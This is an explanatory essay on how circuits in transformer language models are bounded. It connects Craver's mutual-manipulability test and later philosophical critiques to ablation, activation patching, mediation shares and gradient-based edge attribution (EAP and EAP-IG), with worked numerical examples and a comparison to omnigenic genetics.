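# Graded constitutive relevance and the cutoffs that bound neural network circuits

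## Mechanisms, circuits and the test for what belongs to them

In neural network research, a circuit is a part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism of one of its behaviours. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained network does by studying the computations inside it. Engineers design a network's learning procedure, but they do not choose the computations it ends up with. Nothing in a trained network marks which parts serve which behaviour, so anyone who proposes a circuit has to decide which parts to include.

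Philosophers of science face the same decision about cells, brains and machines. They use the term constitutive relevance for the relation between a mechanism's behaviour and the parts whose activities make up that behaviour. In the best-known test for it, from Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007), researchers check whether changing the part changes the behaviour and whether changing the behaviour changes the part. The test gives a yes or no answer, but an experiment on a neural network measures the size of each part's effect, which is often very small, so researchers rank the parts by effect and choose a cutoff. Both fields face the problem of where to put the cutoff and whether anything in the network determines it.

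### How a transformer computes

Most work on circuits concerns transformers, the design behind the language models in ChatGPT and Claude. A language model receives a text and gives a score to every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be words or fragments of words.)

The model first turns the text into a list of vectors, one for each word position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe what happens next as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. At each position the sum starts as an encoding of the word itself, and every layer of the network reads the sum and adds to it. A layer contains several attention heads and one MLP, or multi-layer perceptron. An attention head moves information between positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and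 it adds to the sum a mix of what it has drawn from them, in proportion to the weights. The MLP works on each position separately and applies a nonlinear function to what it finds there. After *L* layers the sum is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the initial encoding and $\text{Attn}_k$ is itself the sum of what the heads in layer *k* have written. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which for a fixed input comes close to a simple rescaling.) A last matrix converts the final sum into one score, or logit, for each word in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

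Because every contribution is added as a separate term, a researcher can remove or replace one and see how the output changes. But later heads and MLPs take the whole sum so far as input, so a change in layer 2 affects the output both directly and through its effects on layers 3 and up.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on in this way, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that a second algorithm has extracted from the network). An edge is a connection that carries one component's output into another's input, for instance from the MLP in layer 2 to a head in layer 9. GPT-2 small, which researchers used for much of the early circuit work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and far more edges than components. A circuit is a subset of these components and edges,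 and everything outside it is its complement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a function that assigns each edge a 1 (in) or a 0 (out), and the best circuit as the one with the fewest 1s that still leaves the model's behaviour unchanged when the researcher disables all the other edges. Researchers judge actual circuits by their faithfulness, completeness and minimality, or roughly, whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour alone, leaves nothing out and includes nothing superfluous.

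### Ablation, patching and two ways to score the output

Given the text "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent a message to", a competent model continues with "Anna". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the mechanism they have found for it includes duplicate-token detection (identifying the name that appears twice), subject inhibition (suppressing that name) and name moving (copying the other name to the output).

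The simplest way to find out whether a head contributes is to ablate it, which means replacing its activation with an uninformative value, such as zero, its average over many prompts, or its activation on an unrelated input. If a researcher sets one head's activation to zero while the model reads the sentence and the model no longer prefers "Anna", the head contributed to that preference.

Patching is more selective because the replacement comes from a chosen second input, such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Anna sent a message to", where the right answer is "Tom". The researcher runs the model on this sentence, stores the head's activation, and inserts it while the model processes the first sentence. Since the two sentences differ in a single word, the patch preserves whatever the head contributes to both, such as raising the probability that a name comes next, and changes only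 what depends on who sent the message. If the answer shifts towards "Tom", the head carries some information about the sender.

Both experiments need a measure of how far the output has moved. The logit difference is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. If "Anna" scores 15 and "Tom" scores 12, the logit difference is 3, and because softmax exponentiates the scores, the model then finds "Anna" about twenty times as probable as "Tom". The KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next words before the intervention, *P*, with the distribution after it, *Q*:

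$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the model gives "Anna" 90% and "Tom" 10% before an ablation, and 50% each after it, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). The KL divergence and the logit difference can disagree. An ablation might make "them" the most likely next word while "Anna" stays three points ahead of "Tom", so that the KL divergence is above zero but the logit difference is unchanged.

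Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also caution, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, that an effect under ablation or patching shows that the behaviour depends on the component but not what the component does. They add that patching results vary with the replacement input and the metric.

### What makes a part a component of a mechanism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts that act and interact in an organised way and are thereby responsible for the phenomenon. Organisation separates a mechanism from a mere aggregate, whose properties are sums of the properties of its parts. A transformer is more than an aggregate, even though its layers add their outputs to a running sum, because each output depends on what earlier layers wrote, which makes the order and connections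 of the layers matter.

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) uses the roundworm *C. elegans* as its standard example. The worm backs up when something touches its head. Touch-sensitive neurons, including one called ALML, convert the touch into an electrical signal, other neurons pass it on, and motor neurons and muscles produce the movement. This explanation is constitutive because it describes what makes up the behaviour. An etiological explanation would describe earlier causes, such as the worm's evolution. Both kinds of explanation also apply to a language model. One can ask how training produced a certain attention head, and what that head contributes when the model outputs the name Anna.

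Craver and colleagues insist that every mechanism is a mechanism of something the worm does, rather than of the worm as such. A car's engine belongs to the mechanism by which the car accelerates and its mud flaps do not, although both are parts of the car. By the same reasoning, a circuit is always for some behaviour of a model, rather than for the model as a whole, and its boundary depends on how one defines that behaviour. Researchers define the behaviour by choosing a set of prompts, a comparison set and an output metric. Barez and colleagues note that some studies define a capability through a whole dataset of queries, while others trace the computation behind the model's response to a single query. The two approaches will probably yield different boundaries.

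Craver's ideal is that a constitutive explanation describes "all and only" the components, activities, properties and organisational features relevant to the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, take this as his standard for telling good explanations in neuroscience from bad ones. By this standard, an explanation fails to the degree that it omits relevant parts or includes irrelevant ones. For a neural network, it is easy to include all the relevant parts, because a researcher has every weight and can record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do for a brain. The difficulty is in leaving out the irrelevant ones. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, observe that one could in principle write down a language model as a single enormous mathematical function and still have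 no real explanation of why it behaves as it does in a given context.

### Mutual manipulability

To say which parts are relevant, Craver took his lead from how neuroscientists experiment. They interfere with a part and watch the whole, and they set the whole going and watch the part. His test, mutual manipulability, combines the two. A part's activity is relevant to the behaviour of a system if

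1. the part belongs to the system;
2. some change to the part's activity changes the system's behaviour; and
3. some change to the system's behaviour changes the part's activity.

Both changes must be possible under the conditions relevant to the request for an explanation. Craver gave a separate condition for irrelevance, under which a part is irrelevant if changing it does not change the behaviour and changing the behaviour does not change the part. If only one of the two manipulations works, the test is inconclusive.

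Such one-sided cases are common enough to matter. For example, performing a cognitive task raises blood flow to a brain region, but preventing the rise would not stop the person from performing the task. The stated conditions leave this case undecided. Baumgartner and Casini point out that Craver's book nevertheless uses the failed manipulation to rule out blood flow, and they conclude that he must have meant the test to be necessary as well as sufficient. Craver and colleagues reply that he offered only a sufficient condition for relevance and a sufficient condition for irrelevance, which leaves some cases undecided. The wording of the conditions seems to support their reply, but the blood-flow argument works only if the test is also necessary.

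A similar problem to the blood-flow case arises in neural networks. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property from a component's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Millière and Buckner warn that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the property. They compare it to throwing block letters into a pond and recovering the word from the ripples, which carry the information even though the pond does not use it. Similarly, a head carries unused information if its activity tracks the repeated name in the sentence about Anna and Tom but ablating it changes nothing.

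The opposite case is a component that the behaviour needs but that does the same thing on every prompt. For example, a head might always write the same vector into the residual stream, and later layers might rely on it. Such a head resembles a background condition, which the behaviour requires but which one would not count as part of its mechanism. Whether a researcher notices the head depends on the type of ablation. Setting its output to zero ruins the answer, but replacing the output with its average changes nothing, because the average is the same vector.

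Critics including Baumgartner and Casini hold that condition 3 is incoherent if it requires an ideal intervention, meaning one that changes the part only by changing the whole. They reason that any change to a whole already consists in a change to some of its parts.

### Matched experiments and causal betweenness

Craver and colleagues' answer was to redescribe the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output. For the worm the input is the touch and the output is the backward movement. To intervene on the behaviour is now simply to supply the input, which is an ordinary cause acting on an ordinary effect further along, and no whole has to act on its own parts. The revised test, which they call matched interlevel experiments, asks for three results. The translation to an attention head is direct:

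| Experiment | Result in the worm | Result for an attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit: supply the input, suppress the part, measure the output | With the ALML neuron out of action, a touch on the head no longer makes the worm back up as before | With the head ablated, the logit difference on the sentence about Anna and Tom falls |
| Stimulate: drive the part directly, measure the output | Current into the neuron makes the worm back up | Patching the head's activation from that sentence into a run on the swapped sentence moves the answer towards "Anna" |
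| Activate: supply the input, record both the part and the output | The neuron fires as the worm responds to the touch | The head attends to "Anna" as the model answers "Anna" |

The stimulation experiment is slightly different for a language model. An experimenter can excite a worm's neuron while nothing touches the worm, but a language model has to run on some text, so the swapped sentence serves as the no-touch condition. The swapped sentence is also the control for the activation experiment, since the head's attention to "Anna" means little if the head attends to "Anna" just as strongly when the right answer is "Tom".

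The revised test adds a matching condition to the three results. The activity that the experimenter suppresses or induces must be of the same kind as the activity recorded in the undisturbed process, and the two must overlap in range. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes the ALML neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but nobody could kill it by brushing the worm with a hair. Both causal claims are true, but they can't be combined because they concern different firing rates. Similarly, a researcher might make a model output "Anna" by multiplying an attention head's output by fifty, yet learn nothing about how the model ordinarily produces that answer. Patching has an advantage here over setting activations to zero, because the head produces the patched value on some input but may never produce zero. Craver and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say in general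 how much overlap is sufficient.

Baumgartner and Casini argue that matching values are not enough. They construct a system in which the input affects the part only under one background condition, and the part affects the output only under two others. Each experiment succeeds if it is run against a suitable background, and the values match, but the input never influences the output through the part. The equivalent for a language model would be a head that responds to the repeated name in one style of sentence and influences the answer only in another. They propose holding the background fixed and blocking the alternative route while testing the one in question. This is laborious in an animal but fairly easy in a network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt and freeze any activation.

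On the 2021 account, the experiments are evidence of causal betweenness. On this view, a part is constitutively relevant when it lies causally between the phenomenon's input and its output, so that the input produces the output "partly or wholly" through an effect on that part. Craver and colleagues liken this to what statisticians call causal mediation, and interpretability researchers already use the same terms. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes explicit that saying an attention head mediates a behaviour is a claim about causal influence within the model.

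Passing the revised test is sufficient for relevance but not necessary, and Baumgartner and Casini object that the test therefore cannot exclude anything. Craver and colleagues give two examples of components it misses. The first is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns. Pedalling does not move the bicycle without it, but there is no way to stimulate a bracket into moving the bicycle. The head that always writes the same vector is similar. The second is the kidney. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself, so removing one usually shows no effect, even though both were working. Similarly, Hu and colleagues report that after a researcher ablates an attention head in a transformer, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. A small effect under ablation is therefore weak evidence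 that the head did little while it was intact.

Neither version of the test accounts for the size of an effect. Mutual manipulability requires "some change" in each direction, the matched experiments test whether an alteration appears, and "partly or wholly" sets no minimum share. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 3, ablating one head reduces it to 1, and ablating another reduces it to 2.97. If both heads also pass the other experiments, both are constitutively relevant, and neither is more so than the other.

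## Why a yes-or-no test admits nearly every component

A head whose removal lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2.97 is an ordinary case in a dense transformer, meaning one in which few or no weights are exactly zero. Almost every head and MLP makes some difference to almost every behaviour, so almost all of them pass mutual manipulability. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Every head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream.
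2. Later heads and MLPs, and the matrix that produces the logits, take the stream as their input.
3. Changing a component's output therefore changes the logits. Since logits are real numbers, a change of exactly zero would be a coincidence.
4. Changing the prompt changes nearly every component's activation.
5. So nearly every component passes the test in both directions and is constitutively relevant.

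If the argument is sound, circuits for different behaviours have nearly the same members. The circuits for choosing "Anna" and for closing a bracket in a line of code would each be almost the whole model. But a mechanism is supposed to be the mechanism of a particular behaviour, and a test that returns nearly the same parts for every behaviour is of little use for finding it.

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

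Heads and MLP layers write to the residual stream by design, but smaller components sometimes write nothing. In some networks a neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its input is negative, and the algorithms that extract learned features usually leave most features at zero on any one prompt. A feature that is zero on both sentences about Anna and Tom contributes to neither answer. The argument is therefore weaker for a list of 50,000 features than for a list of 144 heads, and it is also weaker for networks trained to be sparse.

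A component could also write something that has no effect on later computation. The logit difference depends directly on a single direction in the final sum, the one that separates "Anna" from "Tom", and an MLP in the last layer might write at exactly a right angle to it. But ordinary training doesn't push the MLP towards an exact right angle, and even at that angle its output would slightly alter the normalisation that rescales the whole sum. Mutual manipulability also requires only that some change to the component changes the behaviour, so a head would count as having no effect only if every replacement value a researcher could give it left the logits unchanged.

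The architecture forces some of the zeros. The model predicts the word after "to" from the final sum at that position, so whatever the last layer's MLP writes at the position of "office" cannot affect the prediction. Attention never draws on later positions, so the two sentences produce identical activations at every position before the name that differs. These zeros rule out a component only at particular positions, because the same component also operates at the last position, where it both changes with the prompt and affects the answer.

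Rounding can also turn a small effect into zero. In the common 16-bit number format, the values a computer can store near 15 are about 0.008 apart, so a change of 0.003 in a logit of that size will often disappear. In 32-bit format the gap is about a millionth, so the same change would register. It would be odd if a head's membership in a mechanism depended on the number format.

The last step can fail, because a part can respond to the input and influence the output without passing anything from one to the other. Baumgartner and Casini illustrate this with finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Hair grows if testosterone falls below a threshold, but the drug never affects hair growth if it cannot lower testosterone that far. A transformer built from smooth functions has few such thresholds before the output. Patching also tests for this failure directly, because the researcher inserts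 a value that the other prompt produced. For most heads, the change that the prompt causes will itself move the logits.

### Ten large heads and 134 small ones

Suppose that the logit difference on the sentence about Anna and Tom is simply the sum of what GPT-2 small's 144 heads contribute. In this invented example, 10 heads contribute 0.3 each and the other 134 contribute 0.003 each:

$$10 \times 0.3 + 134 \times 0.003 = 3 + 0.402 = 3.402$$

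A single small head supplies less than 0.1% of the total, so removing it would have a negligible effect. But all 134 together supply about 12%, which is more than any one of the large heads. With every head in place, the model assigns "Anna" about thirty times the probability of "Tom". Without the small heads, the ratio falls to about twenty.

A cutoff of 0.01 removes all the small heads. Keeping half of them would recover half of the 0.4, but since they are all equal, the choice of which half to keep would be arbitrary. Real heads also interact, and later components can compensate for a missing one, so the effect of removing 134 heads at once may be well above or below the sum of their separate effects. A researcher has to ablate them together to measure it.

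One reply to the over-inclusion argument is that an effect has to be detectable. In biology, measurement noise limits how small a detectable effect can be. A network gives essentially the same output each time it runs on the same prompt, so even an effect of 0.003 can be measured on a single prompt. The uncertainty comes from differences between prompts. If a head's effect averages 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, a researcher needs about 4,400 prompts before the average is two standard errors from zero. The same head would therefore be outside the circuit in a study with 1,000 prompts and inside it in a study with 10,000.

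Another reply is that a component must change the model's chosen answer. Craver and colleagues note that many interlevel experiments use on/off variables, so switching the part on or off must do the same to the output. In the example, this requirement excludes the large heads as well as the small ones. "Anna" is still the model's answer without one large head, when the logit difference is 3.1, and without all ten, when it is 0.4.

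The verdicts also depend on the rest of the model. Whether removing a head changes the answer depends as much on the margin between the two names as on the head's own contribution. If the MLPs favoured "Tom" by 3.2, "Anna" would lead by only 0.2, and removing any one large head would reverse the answer. If they favoured "Tom" by 3.4, removing any one small head would reverse it. Each head contributes the same amount in both cases.

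### Three kinds of unwanted member

Besides small contributors, one might also want to leave out background conditions, which Craver and colleagues also call standing conditions. For example, most transformers like GPT-2 contain bias vectors, which are learned constants that a layer adds regardless of the prompt. Patching screens these out because it replaces each one with an identical value from the other prompt.

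Patching does not screen out the small contributors spread across the network. They respond to the prompt and affect the answer as the large heads do, but to a smaller degree, so only a judgement about size can exclude them.

The remaining kind works against the behaviour. Suppose one more head lowers the lead of "Anna" by 0.5, so that the logit difference is 2.9 and ablating the head raises it to 3.4. This head passes mutual manipulability as easily as any other, since the test requires only a change, in either direction. A size cutoff would also keep it, because its effect is larger than any supporting head's.

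Whether the head belongs in the circuit depends on how one describes the phenomenon. The head is an obstacle if the phenomenon is that the model prefers "Anna". But if the phenomenon is that the model prefers "Anna" by 2.9, a circuit without the head gives the wrong number, and the head is more like a governor that limits an engine's speed. Craver and colleagues say that an account of mechanisms must allow for prevention and inhibition, which are common in living things, so a component should not be excluded just because it opposes the effect.

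### What philosophers offer for exclusion

Craver's 2007 book lists three things that experiments should separate from real components: mere correlates, sterile effects and background conditions. A sterile effect, such as the blood flow in a brain scan, is affected by the behaviour but does not affect it. A transformer has exact counterparts of sterile effects, including what the last layer writes at the position of "office". Anything in these three categories completely fails one of the two manipulation tests. Small contributors and opposing heads pass both, so the categories do not cover them.

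The revised test of 2021 is even less help in ruling parts out, because a part can fail it and still be relevant. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the test no longer serves Craver's original aim of telling good explanations from bad.

Baumgartner and Casini give the example of the debate over extended cognition, in which philosophers ask whether objects outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking. One advocate has used the 2021 test to argue that a wearable holographic device is part of the process by which its user predicts protein structures. Baumgartner and Casini object that the test is not neutral in this debate, because it could only support including the device. Similarly, the test could justify adding heads to a network's circuit but not removing any.

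Craver and colleagues could answer that their account of what relevance *is* excludes whatever is not causally between input and output. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the account is unclear about background conditions. The account counts a bicycle's bottom bracket as relevant to riding, although pedalling does not affect the bracket. By that standard, gravity and moderate temperatures seem relevant too. Admitting only parts of the bicycle would exclude them, but the 2021 account describes the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, with no whole for the parts to belong to. This restriction is easy to apply to a neural network, because the model's files list all its parts. It excludes the computer's power supply but still admits every bias vector.

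Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own No De-Coupling theory, which starts from the fact that nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts. A part is a constituent of a phenomenon if it belongs to a set that meets four conditions:

- Parthood: the members of the set are parts of the phenomenon in space and time.
- Coupling: every cause of the phenomenon in the analysis also changes at least one member.
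- Minimality: no member can be dropped without breaking the coupling.
- No de-coupling: the coupling survives however many further causes researchers add to the analysis.

These conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so the theory can exclude parts. Under it, both kidneys are constituents of blood regulation, though perhaps in different sets. The bicycle's bracket is not a constituent of the bicycle's movement, because the two share no causes.

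Minimality removes none of the heads in the 144-head example, not even those with negligible effects. Ablating a small head lowers the logit difference by 0.003, so the ablation causes a change in the phenomenon. Because the heads act independently, the ablation changes no other head. A set without the small head would therefore fail the coupling condition, and the set must include all 144 heads.

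Minimality removes members that are redundant for the coupling, whatever the size of their effects. In a network with several layers, it might even remove an early head with a large effect, because anything that changes that head also changes the later components that read from it, and these may be enough to preserve the coupling. If the phenomenon is described more coarsely, as a preference for "Anna", ablating a small head no longer changes it. But this amounts to requiring that a component change the chosen answer, and it has the same problems.

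*Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) argues that the 2021 account has reduced constitutive relevance to causal mediation without making mechanistic explanation any less powerful. If so, we can quantify how much of the input's effect on the output passes through a part.

### The same problem in genetics

Geneticists encountered over-inclusion when they searched for the genes behind traits such as height. In a genome-wide association study, they compare many people's DNA at very many sites and test whether the variants at each site correlate with the trait. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, recall that researchers in a 1999 study of autism inferred that perhaps 15 or more places in the genome were involved, which seemed a strikingly high number at the time.

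A large study of height found 697 places in the genome with statistically significant effects, which together explained 16% of the variation between people. Boyle and colleagues estimated that 62% of all common variants are associated with a non-zero effect on height. Many of these are associated with height only because they are near a variant that affects it, since people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, but the researchers still estimated that more than 100,000 variants have independent causal effects. The median variant was associated with a height difference of 0.14 millimetres, about a tenth of the median for the significant ones.

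To check that such small effects were real, they tested whether each variant seemed to shift height in the same direction in a separate group of people. The directions tended to agree, even for variants that were far from significant in the original study. This is strong evidence against treating undetected effects as absent. Small effects can also add up. Boyle and colleagues calculate that if 100,000 variants each changed height by 0.15 millimetres, making the "tall" versions just 0.5% more frequent would raise average height by 15 centimetres.

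Their explanation is the omnigenic model. A modest number of core genes affect a disease directly, but cells' regulatory networks are so interconnected that any gene active in the relevant tissue is likely to influence some core gene slightly. These peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so their combined contribution can be far larger than that of the core genes. In the 144-head example, the small heads together contribute less than the ten large ones, but they would contribute more if each contributed 0.023 instead of 0.003.

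The comparison with genetics is limited because association studies measure differences between people, whereas ablation intervenes on a single network. Genetics can also clearly exclude many variants, because those in DNA that is inactive in the relevant tissue contribute little or nothing. A dense transformer runs every head on every prompt, so no head can be excluded for being inactive.

Boyle and colleagues suggest several ways to define a core gene, and each has a counterpart for circuits:

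| Definition of a core gene | Counterpart for a component |
|---|---|
| Once the state of all core genes is fixed, other genes make no further difference | With the circuit's activations fixed, changing the complement does not change the output |
| Damaging the gene has the strongest effects | Ablating the component has the strongest effects |
| The gene has an interpretable link to the disease | Researchers can say what the component contributes |

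The definitions can conflict. In the 144-head example, ten heads have the strongest effects, but fixing those ten does not stop the others from affecting the output, because every head writes directly to the sum. Boyle and colleagues allow that the division between core and peripheral genes may be a matter of degree, and that some diseases may have no core genes.

They also report some evidence that large effects are easier to interpret. In schizophrenia, studies of rare variants, which tend to find larger effects, repeatedly pointed to genes involved in the connections between neurons. An association study of common variants found 108 significant places in the genome, but these were not significantly concentrated in any functional category. A list of everything with an effect may therefore explain little about how a disease works, even if every item belongs on it.

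A narrower phenomenon can still have a long inventory. A disease like diabetes combines several processes, but *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that even the level of a single molecule, urate, can depend on a huge number of genetic variants. Restricting a circuit study to a narrower set of prompts may similarly leave a long list of small contributors.

Philosophers have discussed whether such lists can explain anything. In *Gloomy Prospects and Roller Coasters*, Craver, Dozmorov and colleagues (2020) respond to Eric Turkheimer's argument that association studies of behaviour and psychiatric traits will not yield coherent explanations. They argue that two threats to coherence, heterogeneity and complexity, can each arise without the other. Ordinarily, a trait is called heterogeneous if different people have it for different reasons, and complex if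 many causes combine in the same person.

The distinction is useful for neural networks because researchers often average effects over many prompts. One head might contribute 0.003 on every prompt, while another contributes 0.3 on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the rest. Both average 0.003, so a cutoff of 0.01 on the average removes both. Yet the second head matters as much as any of the ten large ones on the prompts where it is active.

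## Measuring how much a component changes the output

Ranking components requires a number for each one. Craver and colleagues say that an input may act on the output "partly or wholly" through a part, but they give no formula for the part's share and refer instead to Judea Pearl's 2012 work on causal mediation, which provides one.

### The share of an effect that passes through a component

Call the sentence in which Tom sends the message the clean prompt, $x$, and the sentence in which Anna sends it the corrupted prompt, $x'$. Let $Y(x, x')$ be the logit difference ("Anna" minus "Tom") when the model reads $x$ but one head has the activation it would have on $x'$. Then

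$$\text{total effect} = Y(x,x) - Y(x',x')$$
$$\text{removal effect} = Y(x,x) - Y(x,x')$$
$$\text{restoration effect} = Y(x',x) - Y(x',x')$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, so the total effect is 6. Patching the head's corrupted activation into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1, a removal effect of 2. Patching its clean activation into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −3 to −2, a restoration effect of 1. Dividing each by the total effect gives shares of 33% and 17%.

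The 33% is the share that would disappear without the head, and the 17% is the share that the head can produce by itself. They would be equal if the contributions of all components simply added up. They differ because the head has half as much influence when the rest of the model is processing the wrong sentence. Ablating with zeros or averages uses the same removal formula with a different replacement value.

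The components' shares need not add up to 100%. If a head in layer 3 affects the answer only through a head in layer 9, and nothing else carries the information, each mediates the whole effect and their shares add up to 200%. A head that works against the answer has a negative share.

### Baselines, metrics and averages

A head's score depends on the corrupted prompt. Suppose a head's activation indicates that a name has occurred before, but not which name. The swapped sentence also repeats a name, so the head has the same activation on both prompts and scores zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the repeated name with a third one, as if Sally had sent the message. No name repeats then, so the same head would get a nonzero score. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.80 on their clean prompts and 0.03 on their corrupted ones, so after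 the corruption it gave the two names almost equal logits on average. Swapping the names would have pushed it towards the opposite answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, say that the second prompt largely defines the task.

The choice of metric can also change how components rank, because probabilities compress large leads in the logits. If "Anna" and "Tom" are the only candidates, a logit lead of 5 gives "Anna" 99.3%, a lead of 3 gives 95.3%, a lead of 1 gives 73.1%, and a lead of 0 gives 50%. Suppose one head raises the lead from 3 to 5 on one prompt, another raises it from 0 to 1 on a second prompt, and neither affects the other's prompt. Averaged over both prompts, the first head has the larger effect on the logit difference (1 versus 0.5), but the second has the larger effect on the probability (about 12 percentage points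 versus 2). Probabilities can also hide a head that opposes the answer, since removing it when "Anna" is at 99.3% can add at most 0.7 points. Partly for this reason, Hanna and colleagues used logit differences for tasks with a single right answer.

The KL divergence is never negative, so supporting and opposing heads both get positive scores. With the logit difference, researchers have to decide what to do about signs, and whether to average before or after discarding them. Take three invented heads and a set of prompts that falls into two equal halves:

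| Head | Removal effect, first half | Removal effect, second half | Average | Average ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Head A ranks first by average effect, head C by the absolute value of the average, and head B by the average of the absolute values. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used one name for two goals: finding the components that improve performance and finding every component with a strong effect. Head C belongs in the circuit only under the second goal.

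Head B is harder to classify. It might favour whichever name comes first in the sentence, which helps when that name is the answer and hurts otherwise. In a 2025 competition based on MIB, some entrants filtered out components with unstable contributions, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) lists this filtering among the most effective techniques. But such a filter could discard head B, even though no other head in the table has as large an effect on any prompt.

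### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Measuring each effect directly is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in Hanna and colleagues' count, so patching each one on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million runs of the model. In 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed estimating all the effects at once from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. Applied to edges, the method is called edge attribution patching, or EAP. For a single component it works as follows:

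1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the component's activation, $a(x')$.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the activation $a(x)$ and the metric $M$.
3. Work backwards from the metric through the network, as in training, to get the gradient of $M$ with respect to the activation.
4. Multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient, and add up the results.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the estimated change in the metric, up to notation, as

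$$\hat{e} = \left(a(x') - a(x)\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial a}$$

and adds up the scores over all positions in the prompt. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, which are (1, 2) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 3) on the corrupted one, and that the gradient is (2, −0.4). The estimate is −0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−0.4) = −1.4, so the patch should lower the logit difference by 1.4. For an edge, the researcher takes the difference in the sending component's output and the gradient at the receiving component's input. The method is cheap because the two forward runs and the one backward run supply the numbers for every component and edge in the network.

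The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate, equal to its rate at the clean prompt. Suppose the metric equals a component's activation *z* up to a maximum of 1, and that *z* is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The patch lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the metric is flat at *z* = 2, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. The estimate can also be too large. If *z* is 0.9 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, the patch raises the metric by 0.1, but the estimate is a rise of 2.1.

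The method fails completely with the KL divergence. The divergence between the unpatched model and itself is zero, which is its minimum, so the gradient there is zero for every edge.

Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG, borrows a technique called integrated gradients, which other researchers had devised for scoring a model's inputs. Instead of a single gradient at the clean prompt, they average the gradients at *m* points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

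$$\hat{e}_{\text{IG}} = \left(a(x') - a(x)\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial a}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the vectors that encode the words of the two prompts, so the model runs on blends of the two sentences. In the example with a maximum of 1, five evenly spaced points give activations of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, which averages 0.4, so the estimated change is −0.8, close to the true −1. With five points, the method takes about five times as long as EAP. One can also blend the component's activations directly, but this requires repeating the runs for each layer.

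*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that all these versions need a corrupted prompt whose words line up with those of the clean one. Such a prompt is easy to write when it only requires swapping two names, but harder for a behaviour such as writing a polite refusal, which has no obvious one-word alternative.

### How well the estimates work

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and direct patching on GPT-2 small, using six tasks that included indirect object identification, naming a capital's country, and subject-verb agreement. For each task, they scored every edge and built circuits from the 30 to 1,000 edges (sometimes 2,000) with the largest absolute scores. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and the model on corrupted prompts scores 0.

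EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. On capitals it led by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On verb agreement EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because they missed the crucial edge from the word encodings to the first MLP. On indirect object identification, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits from direct patching quickly passed 0.8.

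EAP-IG outperformed EAP even though its estimates of the patching effects were not consistently more accurate. Its scores correlated better with the measured effects, with correlations above 0.8 on all six tasks. But EAP came closer to the correct ranking of all the edges, and EAP-IG identified more of the correct edges only among roughly the top 50. Averaging the gradients at only the clean and corrupted prompts worked about as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement.

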